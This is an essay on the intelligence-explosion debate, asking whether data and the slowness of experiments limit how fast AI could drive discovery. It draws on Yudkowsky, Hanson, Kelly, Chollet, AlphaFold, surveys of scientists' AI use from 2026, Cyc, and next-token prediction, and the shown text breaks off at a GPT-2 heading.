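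Under Newton's law, however, all masses attract one another, including two falling apples. Their attraction is too weak to see in a video, so the video seems to count against the law. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons, which would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (The post gives about a tenth of this distance because it does not divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Averaging over many videos would not remove the problem, because two apples side by side alter the airflow between them, and the air may push them together. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 18th century, he needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

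Simpler theories also explain the fall. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might accelerate downwards by nature, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, the machine would have to assume an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. A video of an apple also contains neither of the classic pieces of evidence for general relativity, which were a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century beyond what Newton's theory predicted, and a bending of starlight near the Sun by less than a thousandth of a degree.

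The spaceship example weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to. Einstein developed general relativity from the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A machine that considered the spaceship would have one of his starting points, but no evidence that he was right.

In the replies, a supporter of Yudkowsky's broader point argued that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory for a mind used to curved geometry, and that the time needed to calculate with a theory doesn't affect whether it is true. The physicist conceded that relativity was the natural next step for Einstein, who already knew the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that light has a constant speed, but argued that a machine with three frames doesn't know these things. A webcam also makes them hard to discover, because it reduces the whole spectrum of light to three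 numbers per pixel. The supporter declined to defend the three-frame claim itself, and the physicist acknowledged that no real AI would have so little data.

### Ideal reasoners and physical ones

Much of this dispute comes from confusing idealised reasoners with ones that could physically exist. Yudkowsky's standard for efficient use of data was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the data, and each extra bit of program length halves its starting weight. The method then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It requires unlimited computation, so no physical machine can carry it out.

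For such a reasoner the apple claim is true but trivial, because it was already considering general relativity before the first frame. The frames could change only how much weight it gives each theory. Suppose general relativity takes 30 bits more to write down than Newton's theory. It then starts with about a billionth of the weight of Newton's theory. Both theories predict the same pixels, so no number of apple videos would provide evidence for one over the other, and the ratio would stay the same. This is also true if relativity is the shorter theory, though it would then start with the greater weight.

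A further difficulty, raised in a reply to the physicist, is that a complete hypothesis has to predict the pixels, so it must describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics. Describing those objects takes far more bits than describing the laws. An ideal reasoner might therefore prefer wrong, more complicated laws if they shorten the rest of the description.

A physical reasoner can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible hypotheses. Participants in a 2022 LessWrong discussion argued about whether this makes inference from a single frame impossible. One thought a patient programmer could do the first steps. The programmer could work out the picture's width from the regular intervals at which the data almost repeat, and could notice that the values come in threes. The next step could be to try treating the picture as a flat view of solid objects, since a program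 that draws such views needs geometry but no physics and can be only 35 lines long.

An opponent replied that nobody could find such a program by blind search, because there are about 10^154 possible 64-byte programs and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. But the first participant meant that the programmer would start with a list of perhaps a million plausible kinds of model and refine each one. That is feasible, but most of the work is then in producing the list. In people, evolution and experience produce it. Another opponent observed that finding a structure doesn't reveal its meaning. Someone who receives an unlabelled recording from a machine may notice that it repeats every 20 bytes but still can't tell whether the numbers are temperatures or pressures.

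### Information and problem-solving power

In *Information theory and FOOM* (2009), the LessWrong contributor PhilGoetz compared evolution with science to try to estimate how much ability a given amount of information can yield. About 64% of known protein domains, the modules from which cells build proteins, evolved before cells with nuclei branched off some two billion years ago. Evolution has therefore added new genetic information ever more slowly, while the intelligence of the most intelligent organisms has risen ever faster. PhilGoetz suggested that one could build at best a bacterium with 51% of the information in human DNA, and a chimpanzee with 95% to 99%.

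In science, by contrast, the numbers of scientists and papers doubled every 10 to 15 years, but by PhilGoetz's estimate important discoveries took 50 to 100 years to double between 1600 and 1940. If an AI drew conclusions from information as productively as evolution turned genes into intelligence, it could find vastly more in existing knowledge than people have. PhilGoetz assumed that evolved information i grows with time t as log t and that intelligence grows as e^t, which makes intelligence e^(e^i) as a function of i. PhilGoetz did not fit these curves to data, called the assumptions irresponsible, and identified the analogy between producing knowledge and producing intelligence as the argument's weak step.

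Commenters found other weaknesses. One pointed out that bits have to be about something, since shuffling the pieces of a working program makes it useless without changing the number of bits. Another argued that biologists are more likely to have discovered widespread protein families, which tend to be old, so the figures exaggerate how early the information arose. Others questioned the count of "important" discoveries, since historians often recognise an invention's importance only decades later.

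PhilGoetz made the most damaging concession in a reply, agreeing that more complex animals are more intelligent because they can extract more information from their surroundings. If so, the last few per cent of the genome brought such large gains partly because they built brains that collect new data, so those gains are no evidence of how much anyone could infer from a fixed stock of data.

### Noise and sparse measurement

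Even a reasoner with the right theory may be unable to predict what happens next. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines the argument that this limits how much intelligence is useful. Weather forecasters know the relevant physics well, but they have few measurements compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and better reasoning cannot replace the missing measurements. Small initial errors also grow. If an error doubles every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead requires an initial error 32 times smaller, and forecasting twenty days further ahead requires one about 1,000 times smaller.

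Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest on world events. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead. At the end of the first year they had an error score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others, on a scale where 0 is perfect and constant fifty-fifty guesses score 0.5. They divided only a few hours a day among many questions, so Sotala infers that they did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else.

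This shows that people differ greatly in how well they forecast from public information, but it doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of data, because the superforecasters looked things up. One of them, asked whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would reveal polonium, began by finding out how long traces of polonium last. A comparison with intelligence analysts would separate the two better, since the analysts also had secret data. The superforecasters reportedly did about 30% better, but Sotala warns that the figure comes from an unnamed participant quoted in a newspaper.

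Better theory can also extend how far ahead people can predict. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, which let them use cues that earlier forecasters could not interpret. The limit on geopolitical forecasting looks firmer, since accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years. Sotala concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human prediction, but leaves open how much faster than humans it could learn. Constraints such as the width of the birth canal and the energy that neurons consume limit human brains, and he sees no reason why the returns to intelligence should start to diminish at exactly that limit.

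### The missing experiment

In 2008 a reader named Pearson proposed testing the apple claim directly by giving a limited version of Solomonoff induction three frames of a moving ball and seeing whether it produced anything like modern physics. Yudkowsky replied that any AI able to take this test would be too dangerous to experiment on. Pearson answered that a much weaker program would be enough. He was right, since even a small program could show how quickly the correct law rises in its ranking of hypotheses. Nobody in either the 2008 or the 2023 discussion reported running such a test.

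Language models are poor subjects for testing how much can be inferred from a few observations. In 2023 a commenter asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to play a superintelligence watching an apple, and it proposed a universal force pulling objects towards the centre of the Earth, but its training text had already covered gravity. Comparisons of how much language children and models need are more informative about learning in general, but they don't test whether a machine can discover an unfamiliar law. The closest thing to a test was a LessWrong puzzle that gave readers a data file without a description. A commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* described working out what the file contained, but already knew how computers store data.

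It is also unsettled which of the two theories of gravity is simpler. One commenter suggested writing the laws and the scene description as programs and comparing their lengths with the amount of information in a video, but thought this would be too much work.

The more important unknown for a fast takeoff is how many undiscovered conclusions existing records already support. People who expect a fast takeoff can point to Mercury's orbit. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that it differed from what Newtonian theory predicted, and Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy 56 years later. A better reasoner might have explained it sooner, but only by using measurements of Mercury's position that astronomers had spent generations collecting.

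## Does discovery have to wait for experiments?

In his late 2008 blog essay *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly wrote about problems where, unlike with Mercury's orbit, nobody has collected the data yet. He called the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism" and said it doesn't work.

Kelly saw nothing in the universe or in our minds to rule out a machine smarter than people, and thought one might well emerge by 2045 or long before. But he objected to a scenario that he attributed to believers in the Singularity, the point at which they expect self-improving machines to make the future unrecognisable. In it, a superhuman AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins in a few more hours, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a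 device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

According to Kelly, the facts needed for such feats are missing. The scientific literature doesn't contain enough information about how cells age, so no reader could work out the answer from it, however intelligent. Somebody has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. Simulations run faster, but Kelly argued that testing them against real cells also takes calendar time. (This is not always so. Researchers can check a model of ageing against the records of patients whom doctors began following decades ago.)

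The essay contains several predictions that events could contradict:

| Kelly's prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| On the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears, "not much" happens | Large changes in technology or society within a day |
| No instant discoveries follow in the first minute, hour, day or year | Important discoveries, confirmed almost at once |
| Immortality takes many generations of experiments on living organisms | A treatment that stops ageing after few such experiments |
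| Nanotechnology, brain upgrades and immortality don't come at once, but unexpected benefits do | Any of the three soon after superhuman AI |

Kelly also hoped that AI would significantly accelerate discovery, so faster science wouldn't refute him. His second prediction is too broad as he worded it. A mathematical proof is a discovery that needs no experiment, and AI systems have already proved major theorems. The prediction is much more plausible for biology and medicine, from which Kelly took most of his examples.

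### Are laboratories short of scientists or of time?

In early 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked a mailing list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. One of his seven candidates was gathering empirical information through experiments and interaction with an environment. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) replied that none of the seven was likely to prevent an explosion, by which they meant a rise from human level to roughly 100 or 1,000 times that level. They would count even a rise that took a century as an explosion, though it would not be a fast takeoff.

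They conceded that some experiments may be impossible to speed up, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month, but they thought nobody could tell in advance which ones. For example, an experimenter who seems to need to wait for a silicon crystal to grow might find a tiny experiment that yields the same information sooner.

Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument was that research is plainly short of good scientists, and that it would be an unlikely coincidence if experiments had also reached their maximum speed at the same time, because the two limits are unrelated. They noted that companies complain about the cost of research staff, not about how slowly natural processes run. More scientists would surely find faster methods, they argued, so the limit on experiments must lie further ahead.

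A simple formula shows how much further ahead it would have to be. Suppose that a project spends a share s of its time waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking, and that AI makes the thinking k times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If waiting takes up 20% of the time, the project can finish at most five times sooner, even if the thinking takes no time. A thousandfold gain requires waits to take up less than 0.1% of the time, or else a way to shorten them. The coincidence argument makes it plausible that s, the share of time spent waiting, is well below 1 and that clever people can reduce it, but it gives no reason to expect them to cut it to one part in a thousand. Loosemore and Goertzel openly made the same assumption at the end of their article, writing that a thousand years of science might arrive in one year if the speed of physical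 experiments didn't become a significant factor.

In answering the other limits, they said that if the AI's own software proved too complex to improve, the AI could leave it alone and move to faster hardware. But faster hardware was their own example of something that requires a laboratory and possibly slow experiments, so this fallback is more exposed to Kelly's objection than improving the software would be.

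### Faster, smaller and better-chosen experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly on a futurist blog, divided the dispute into two questions: how much data a conclusion requires, and how quickly anyone can collect it.

On the first of these, the post listed inventions that came much later than they could have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight took place in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the 17th century. These are good examples of knowledge delayed by the lack of an idea. But they apply better to engineering than to medicine, since a balloon can be tested in an afternoon, and they can't show how many such ideas remain.

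The post also cited an experiment in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, so they only needed enough information to pick his face from memory.

*Think Twice* proposed that an AI could collect data faster by speeding up experiments, getting more from each one, running many in parallel and choosing the most useful ones. For example, it suggested replacing a weight dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a cell-sized grain of diamond dropped in a microscopic vacuum chamber. The physics is right, since a fall of 56 metres takes about 3.4 seconds and a fall of a hundredth of a millimetre takes 1.4 milliseconds, less than a two-thousandth as long. But miniaturisation speeds up this experiment because the time depends on the distance fallen. Shrinking the equipment around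 a cell, which is already small, won't make the cell age faster.

Parallel experiments are the more important proposal. The post described a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Suppose that one of 1,000 genes causes a disease, and that a week-long test can show whether any chosen group of genes contains it. Someone with little equipment could halve the list each week and find the gene in ten weeks, while someone with 1,000 test stations could check every gene separately and finish in one week. Abundant equipment can therefore replace a series of experiments with a single round, provided that the right answer is on the list. If the results point to something that nobody had listed, a second round is needed. Each round also takes at least as long as its longest experiment, however much equipment is available.

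The post then described a hypothetical mind that runs ten million times faster than a human one, and claimed that its calendar might be measured in microseconds. That speed works against the argument, because one day of waiting for a cell culture would feel like 27,000 years to such a mind, and it would spend nearly all its time on biology waiting. The post's better answer is that a process needs to be measured only until someone understands it well enough to simulate it, after which the simulation can run at any speed. A reader of Kelly's essay made a similar point about "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of real systems, but added that they won't cover everything.

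### Must a machine interact with the world to become intelligent?

Kelly wrote about what a superhuman AI could achieve, but others have argued that a machine can't become superhuman without experimenting. Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher, took this view around 2011 in answering a questionnaire about the risks of AI. Asked how likely a human-level machine was to modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, days or less than five years, he answered "epsilon (essentially zero)". He wasn't sure what intelligence is, but he didn't think introspection could turbocharge it, because intelligence "involves experimenting with the world and seeing what works". He thought a model of the world was excellent for proposing solutions but insufficient for evaluating them.

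In the questionnaire's next scenario, the machine had a very fast internet connection. Littman kept his answer for a takeoff within days but raised his probability of a takeoff within five years from zero to 1%, since five years would allow some experimentation. The change shows that he thought the need for experiments would delay a takeoff rather than make it impossible. His figures are unusually precise for this debate, but nobody can check them until a human-level machine exists. Littman gave even odds of one by 2062, and jefftk (2017) reported in *Conversation with Michael Littman* that six years later Littman still thought it was very far off.

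One reader replied that a dangerous machine would only have to be good at physics and engineering. The reader thought it could probably work out the laws of physics from very little data, and that some engineering problems, such as protein folding, needed only more computing power. A participant in another discussion of the question argued that virtual environments would work as well as the real one, because they contain plenty of complexity and difficult problems such as the board game Go.

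Whether a virtual world is good enough depends on what is being evaluated. The rules of Go and chess determine who has won, but a simulated liver can evaluate a drug only as far as its programmers understood livers. Littman's distinction between proposing and evaluating therefore holds for drug testing but not for Go, and much of the work of writing better software is closer to Go.

The AI researcher François Chollet went further in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system made up of a body, an environment, other people and their culture. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. Chollet wrote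 that our environment, not our brain, is currently the bottleneck to our intelligence.

Yudkowsky's answer, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), accepts that a mind needs some experience of its situation. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. He denied that "some" implies "a lot", and illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

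(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, a couple of hundred tosses will usually bring the estimate within a few percentage points of the true value. A specialised rule that assumes 73% from the start has almost no lasting advantage, and it fails for coins with a different bias. Yudkowsky concluded that a general learner can adapt to its situation quickly. He asked why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body.

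The reply shows that Chollet's argument doesn't prove impossibility. It doesn't establish that the necessary experience is small, as Yudkowsky himself acknowledged, and the coin example shows why it may not be. Halving the remaining error takes about four times as many tosses, and a faster mind can't make the coin land sooner. This hardly matters when a toss takes a second, but it matters a great deal when each toss is a five-year clinical trial.

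Yudkowsky's other main example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He saw no reason why a more general system couldn't surpass human methods of reasoning and scientific investigation in the same way. Littman would have objected that scientific investigation lacks the perfect judge that Go has.

### AlphaFold as a test

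Kelly's scenario, the reader's reply to Littman and Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet all mentioned protein folding as something a powerful AI might solve by thinking, so it makes an unusually good test. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in the laboratory, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments measure them. The organisers used structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published, so the program could not have looked up the answers.

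DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971, rather than having it calculate the shapes from the laws of physics. Given a new chain, the program first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often has to be matched on the other. The network combines these clues with what it learned from the measured structures to predict each atom's position and estimate how accurate the prediction is.

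*Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026), an essay by one of DeepMind's research leaders, counts protein folding as a grand challenge that AI has solved. Implement Consulting Group's *The Discovery Accelerator Science and AI Whitepaper* puts the number of predicted structures at 200 million, nearly 1,200 for each measured structure in the training data. This is strong evidence against the broadest form of Kelly's claim, because AI predicted the structures from existing data and biologists did not have to wait for a separate experiment on each protein. Laboratory measurements confirmed the predictions for the shapes in the contest.

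Kelly's supporters can reply that the experiments came first. Laboratories had spent half a century filling the archive, and the reader who thought protein folding needed only computing power was wrong about how it would be solved. Researchers can repeat the method wherever a similar archive exists, but few fields have tens of thousands of careful measurements, in the same format, of what they want to predict.

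AlphaFold 2 also left much unpredicted. When DeepMind released its predictions for human proteins in 2021, only 58% of the amino acids had confident predictions. Some of the rest belong to stretches that have no fixed shape. The program predicted a single static structure for each protein, without showing how it moves, and was not designed to predict the effects of small mutations. Later versions could also predict the shapes that proteins form with other molecules, including drugs, but even a perfect picture of a drug attached to its target doesn't show whether the drug will harm the patient's liver. AlphaFold's use is also narrower than its fame suggests. Fengli Xu, a professor at Tsinghua University, told ScienceNews.dk, in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, that few hands go up when he asks scientists whether AlphaFold would help with their research.

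In August 2026 AI came closer to the step in Kelly's scenario where a machine designs proteins and orders them from a laboratory. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude models had designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, a task that used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. The models succeeded for 14 targets, but only 22% to 35% of the individual designs worked in laboratory tests.

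The machine couldn't tell which of its designs would work, so a laboratory had to test them, but it could do so in a single round. If each design had an independent 22% chance of working, the laboratory would need to test 13 to be 95% sure of at least one success, and at 35% it would need only 7. In practice the chances are not independent, since every design failed against one target. Experiments remained necessary, but the number of rounds was small, much as Kelly's critics had expected in 2013. The result didn't confirm the rest of what they expected, because a protein that attaches to its target is only an early step towards a drug and much further from a self-assembling factory.

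### More ideas than anyone can test

If Kelly was right, AI that makes thinking easier should leave scientists with more hypotheses than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026, *AI in Science*) looked for this surplus in a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

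The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Peter Hall reported in the *Scientific American* article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Of those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

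This fits the experiment claim's prediction and also answers Loosemore and Goertzel's argument from coincidence. In 2011 science may well have been limited by a shortage of thinking rather than of experiments. Once thinking became more plentiful, the shortage of experiments appeared within a few years, so the limit set by experiments was not far beyond the limit set by thinking.

The survey results are compatible with faster discovery, though. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. If AI lets it think of 15 and test 12, the backlog grows by three a month, but the laboratory learns 20% more than before. Codreanu and colleagues asked scientists about their experience and did not count confirmed discoveries. They also recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI.

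Other evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary of that report, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing, and much less for generating ideas and collecting data, the tasks they rated as most important in a survey. They hardly used it for the fifth of tasks at which AI is least capable, which includes most physical work. Google DeepMind researchers expect the imbalance to grow, and their *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

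### Automated laboratories and drug trials

One remedy is to let machines run the experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories staffed by AI, told Peter Hall that automated physical laboratories are still fairly limited, mostly to some kinds of chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate. Robots that handle real materials raise safety problems that software doesn't, and the existing laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Simulation can't easily replace physical experiments, because larger and more complex experiments need larger models, and the data to train those models are scarce.

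These obstacles are mostly matters of cost and engineering, so they could be overcome. But even a perfect robot would remove only the delays that people cause, and drug trials show how much of the total delay that might be. The company Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, and design a molecule that acts on that target, using AI for both steps. People first received the drug in 2021, and the results of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients appeared in 2025.

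Kelly could rightly say that the human trials took longer than the design, but each patient in the mid-stage trial took the drug for only 12 weeks. Nearly all of the other three and a half years went on approvals, earlier safety tests, recruiting patients and analysing results. Some of this is necessary caution, since a safety test on a few volunteers has to come before a trial on many. Much of it is organisation, which better planning or more money could shorten. Kelly's "calendar time" therefore includes a biological part, which took only weeks in this trial, and a much longer human part. For a treatment against ageing, with the 60-year wait that Transformer described, the biological part would be much longer than the human part.

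### Limits on the world and limits on the machine

Most of Kelly's examples concern what AI can do to the outside world, and the evidence there largely supports him. AI can now help design proteins and molecules much faster than before, but the designs still have to be tested in laboratories and patients. A more intelligent AI can reduce the number of experiments needed and run more of them at once, so the delay in a given field is not fixed. But where one experiment takes years and the next depends on its result, even a superhuman AI would need years.

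However, a fast takeoff requires AI to improve AI, not to cure ageing. Most AI experiments consist of training a program and measuring how well it does, so their speed depends on the supply of chips rather than on biological processes. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster in a virtual world, where they could use computers but could not carry out new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI progress might go 50 times faster instead of 1,000, since their computer experiments would still take time. In the formula above, a factor of 50 means that waiting for experiments takes up about 2% of today's research time. Yudkowsky gave no evidence for his figure, and if waiting takes up 20%, the factor falls to about 5.

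Anthropic's economists compared fields more systematically. In their scenarios, today's AI roughly doubles research output in computer science and statistics, and the gain reaches 15 to 16 times if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. The gains are lower in biology and chemistry because of laboratory work, the news site Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The economists present these figures as consequences of their assumptions, not forecasts. Even so, the ranking of the fields is what one would expect if physical experiments were a serious limit on medicine and a minor one on software.

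The separation isn't complete. Faster chips would eventually require new factories and materials, and so the slow laboratory experiments on hardware that Loosemore and Goertzel described. An AI that redesigned its own learning algorithm would learn nothing about livers by doing so, and its skill at medicine would lag behind its skill at programming until new medical data arrived. It might become much better at choosing which medical data to collect, though. An AI could improve for years at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, while the first drug it had designed was still in trials. Littman, with his 1% figure, and Chollet, in his argument from the environment, instead treated intelligence as a single quantity that the world either limits or doesn't.

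## Would knowledge have to be entered by hand?

People have already discovered much of what a machine would need to know, so that knowledge doesn't have to wait for new experiments. In 2008 nobody had a good way to get it into a computer, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much this mattered. Hanson thought AI systems learned slowly because they had too little "content", the knowledge a mind holds, so somebody would first have to build up a large body of it for them. Yudkowsky thought they lacked the right "architecture", the structure that acquires and uses knowledge, and that a well-designed machine would pick up the content by itself.

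### Cyc

Hanson took his view from Douglas Lenat, who had concluded that his program Eurisko stopped making progress because it contained too little knowledge. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense, one assertion at a time, in a logical language that a program could reason with. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called content "the bottleneck or chokepoint to achieving AI" in a 1993 article, which Hanson quoted in *I Heart Cyc* (2008). This is an early data-bottleneck argument, though Lenat believed enough labour would remove the bottleneck.

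Lenat expected rapid progress once people had primed this "knowledge pump". According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), he predicted that Cyc would then learn by reading ordinary text and running its own scientific experiments.

Lenat (1995) thought the obvious shortcut, having a program extract the knowledge from books, wouldn't work for common sense. Textbooks and encyclopaedias, even those for children, don't state that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table, because their writers assume that every reader knows such things.

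In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. By Liu's figures, the project eventually took 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and produced about 30 million assertions. The labour matched Lenat's higher estimate, but the number of assertions was about 60 times his higher estimate for rules. Cyc still didn't learn by itself. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Its knowledge included the facts that an apple falls when someone lets go of it and that an apple is not bigger than a person.

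### Is a database knowledge?

Yudkowsky had dismissed Cyc long before that. In his replies to Hanson's post, he called its contents "fake knowledge" and proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with a little counting and logic, and nothing about the real world. Hanson answered that people couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word they heard or spoke with a random symbol.

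A reader gave a better answer, using an idea from cryptography. A short coded message may have many decodings, but a long enough message has only one that makes sense. In the same way, "G1757 is on G1759" could mean that a cat is on a mat or that a dog is on a sofa. If the database also describes the shape of G1757's pupils, that rules out the dog. With enough statements, the symbols might fit only one interpretation, although finding it could take an enormous amount of computing.

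Another reader, Marcello, supported Yudkowsky. He compared Cyc's entries to a dollar bill on an island where nobody has seen one, which is not money there because nobody can use it as money. He pointed out that hundreds of books had taught people to play Go at a strong amateur level, but programmers who could read them had not managed to write a program that played as well. He concluded that obtaining the information was easy and processing it was hard.

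Hanson made two testable predictions. The first was that serious AI projects would import Cyc's contents if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought. The second was that machines would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary writing, because Cyc was more structured and easier to parse. One reader wouldn't take the second prediction for granted. Another asked whether he was imagining an AI that ignored Cyc and went straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web.

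Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson compared a mind to New York. If someone built a better-planned city in the desert, few people would move there, because a city's value lies mostly in its inhabitants and the many specific things they do. Likewise, a machine built in a basement with hardly any knowledge would stay far behind the rest of the world unless it could inherit what people knew. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people, yet they don't outperform people in any science by having more relevant knowledge. Hanson attributed the human advantage to language and culture. The example doesn't settle whether architecture or content matters more, since the ability to use language is part of a mind's architecture and what people accumulate through language is content.

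Yudkowsky then argued that Hanson had to show both that a mind needs content and, crucially, that there was "no master trick to learning or producing content". If there was such a trick, a machine could download what people knew from the internet. Hanson allowed that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. Yudkowsky said that each year Cyc failed to take off had falsified Lenat's theory a little more.

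### A library that computers could not read

In a 2011 blog post against the idea of the Singularity, the computer scientist Nick Szabo gave a reason to doubt that downloading would help. He wrote that even with vast stores of knowledge such as Wikipedia, "almost all such data is to a computer nearly meaningless". He compared a computer to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, if she had also lost most of her sense of touch. He thought the bottleneck between people and computers was far narrower than the one between people, and observed that programmers spend most of their time on user interfaces and on converting data from one form to another.

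This was a mostly fair description of software in 2011. Search engines could find a page about livers but could not answer a new question about them. Szabo, however, gave it as a reason to expect no runaway growth in AI, which required the description to stay true of later software.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion in 2014. Machines couldn't yet read, so the first one that could would have all human writing available to it. Yudkowsky had called this kind of situation a resource overhang in 2008, and compared it to a big bucket of resources behind a locked door. *Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's chapter as saying that recalcitrance, a term in his equation, might therefore be very low at this stage on the way to superintelligence.

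A comment on those notes raised the serious objection that a human-level machine that could read very fast would already have read most of the internet while it was less capable and still learning to read. Developers use whatever sources of improvement they can find, so the overhang would probably be gone before AI reached human level. Someone suggested in reply that less capable machines might be unable to read at all, but conceded that this didn't explain why the ability would appear suddenly. Another participant doubted that reading would be enough, since people learn most from practice and setbacks.

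### How guessing the next token extracts knowledge

Language models ended up learning to read and reading the library in a single process. For example, a story might say "Anna skipped lunch and fell asleep on the sofa. When she woke up, she was", and the next word is "hungry".

1. A program replaces each token with a number. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The numbers are arbitrary, so nothing about the number for "hungry" connects it with food.
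2. The model starts with random parameters and gives every token roughly the same probability. If it gives the correct token a probability p, the cost of the guess is −log₂ p bits. At 1/50,257, that is 15.6 bits.
3. Training lowers this cost, and over many passages the easiest savings come first. Some words are common, and an adjective often follows "she was". This might raise the probability of "hungry" to 1/1,000, at a cost of 10 bits.
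4. Further savings are harder to find. To give "hungry" a probability of 1/4, at a cost of 2 bits, the model needs parameters that reflect how people who miss a meal get hungry and how nobody eats while asleep.

Lenat was right that writers don't state such facts. But their stories are consistent with them, and a learner that has to predict millions of stories predicts more accurately if it picks them up. Learning stated facts helps in the same way. A model that can complete "The capital of France is" predicts more accurately on every page that mentions the French government in Paris. Models learn skills from text in which someone is carrying out a task. The web contains questions followed by answers, sentences followed by their translations, and long posts followed by "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a summary. Predicting the answer, translation or summary amounts to doing the task.

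Language models also give an unexpected result on Yudkowsky's test with random symbols. A language model receives only arbitrary numbers from the start, so a developer could shuffle the whole vocabulary before training and get an equally good model. The model learns everything from the patterns in which the symbols occur, as the reader who gave the cat-on-the-mat example had argued. That reader also foresaw the enormous amount of computing this would take, which turned out to be affordable.

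### GPT-2 and GPT-3

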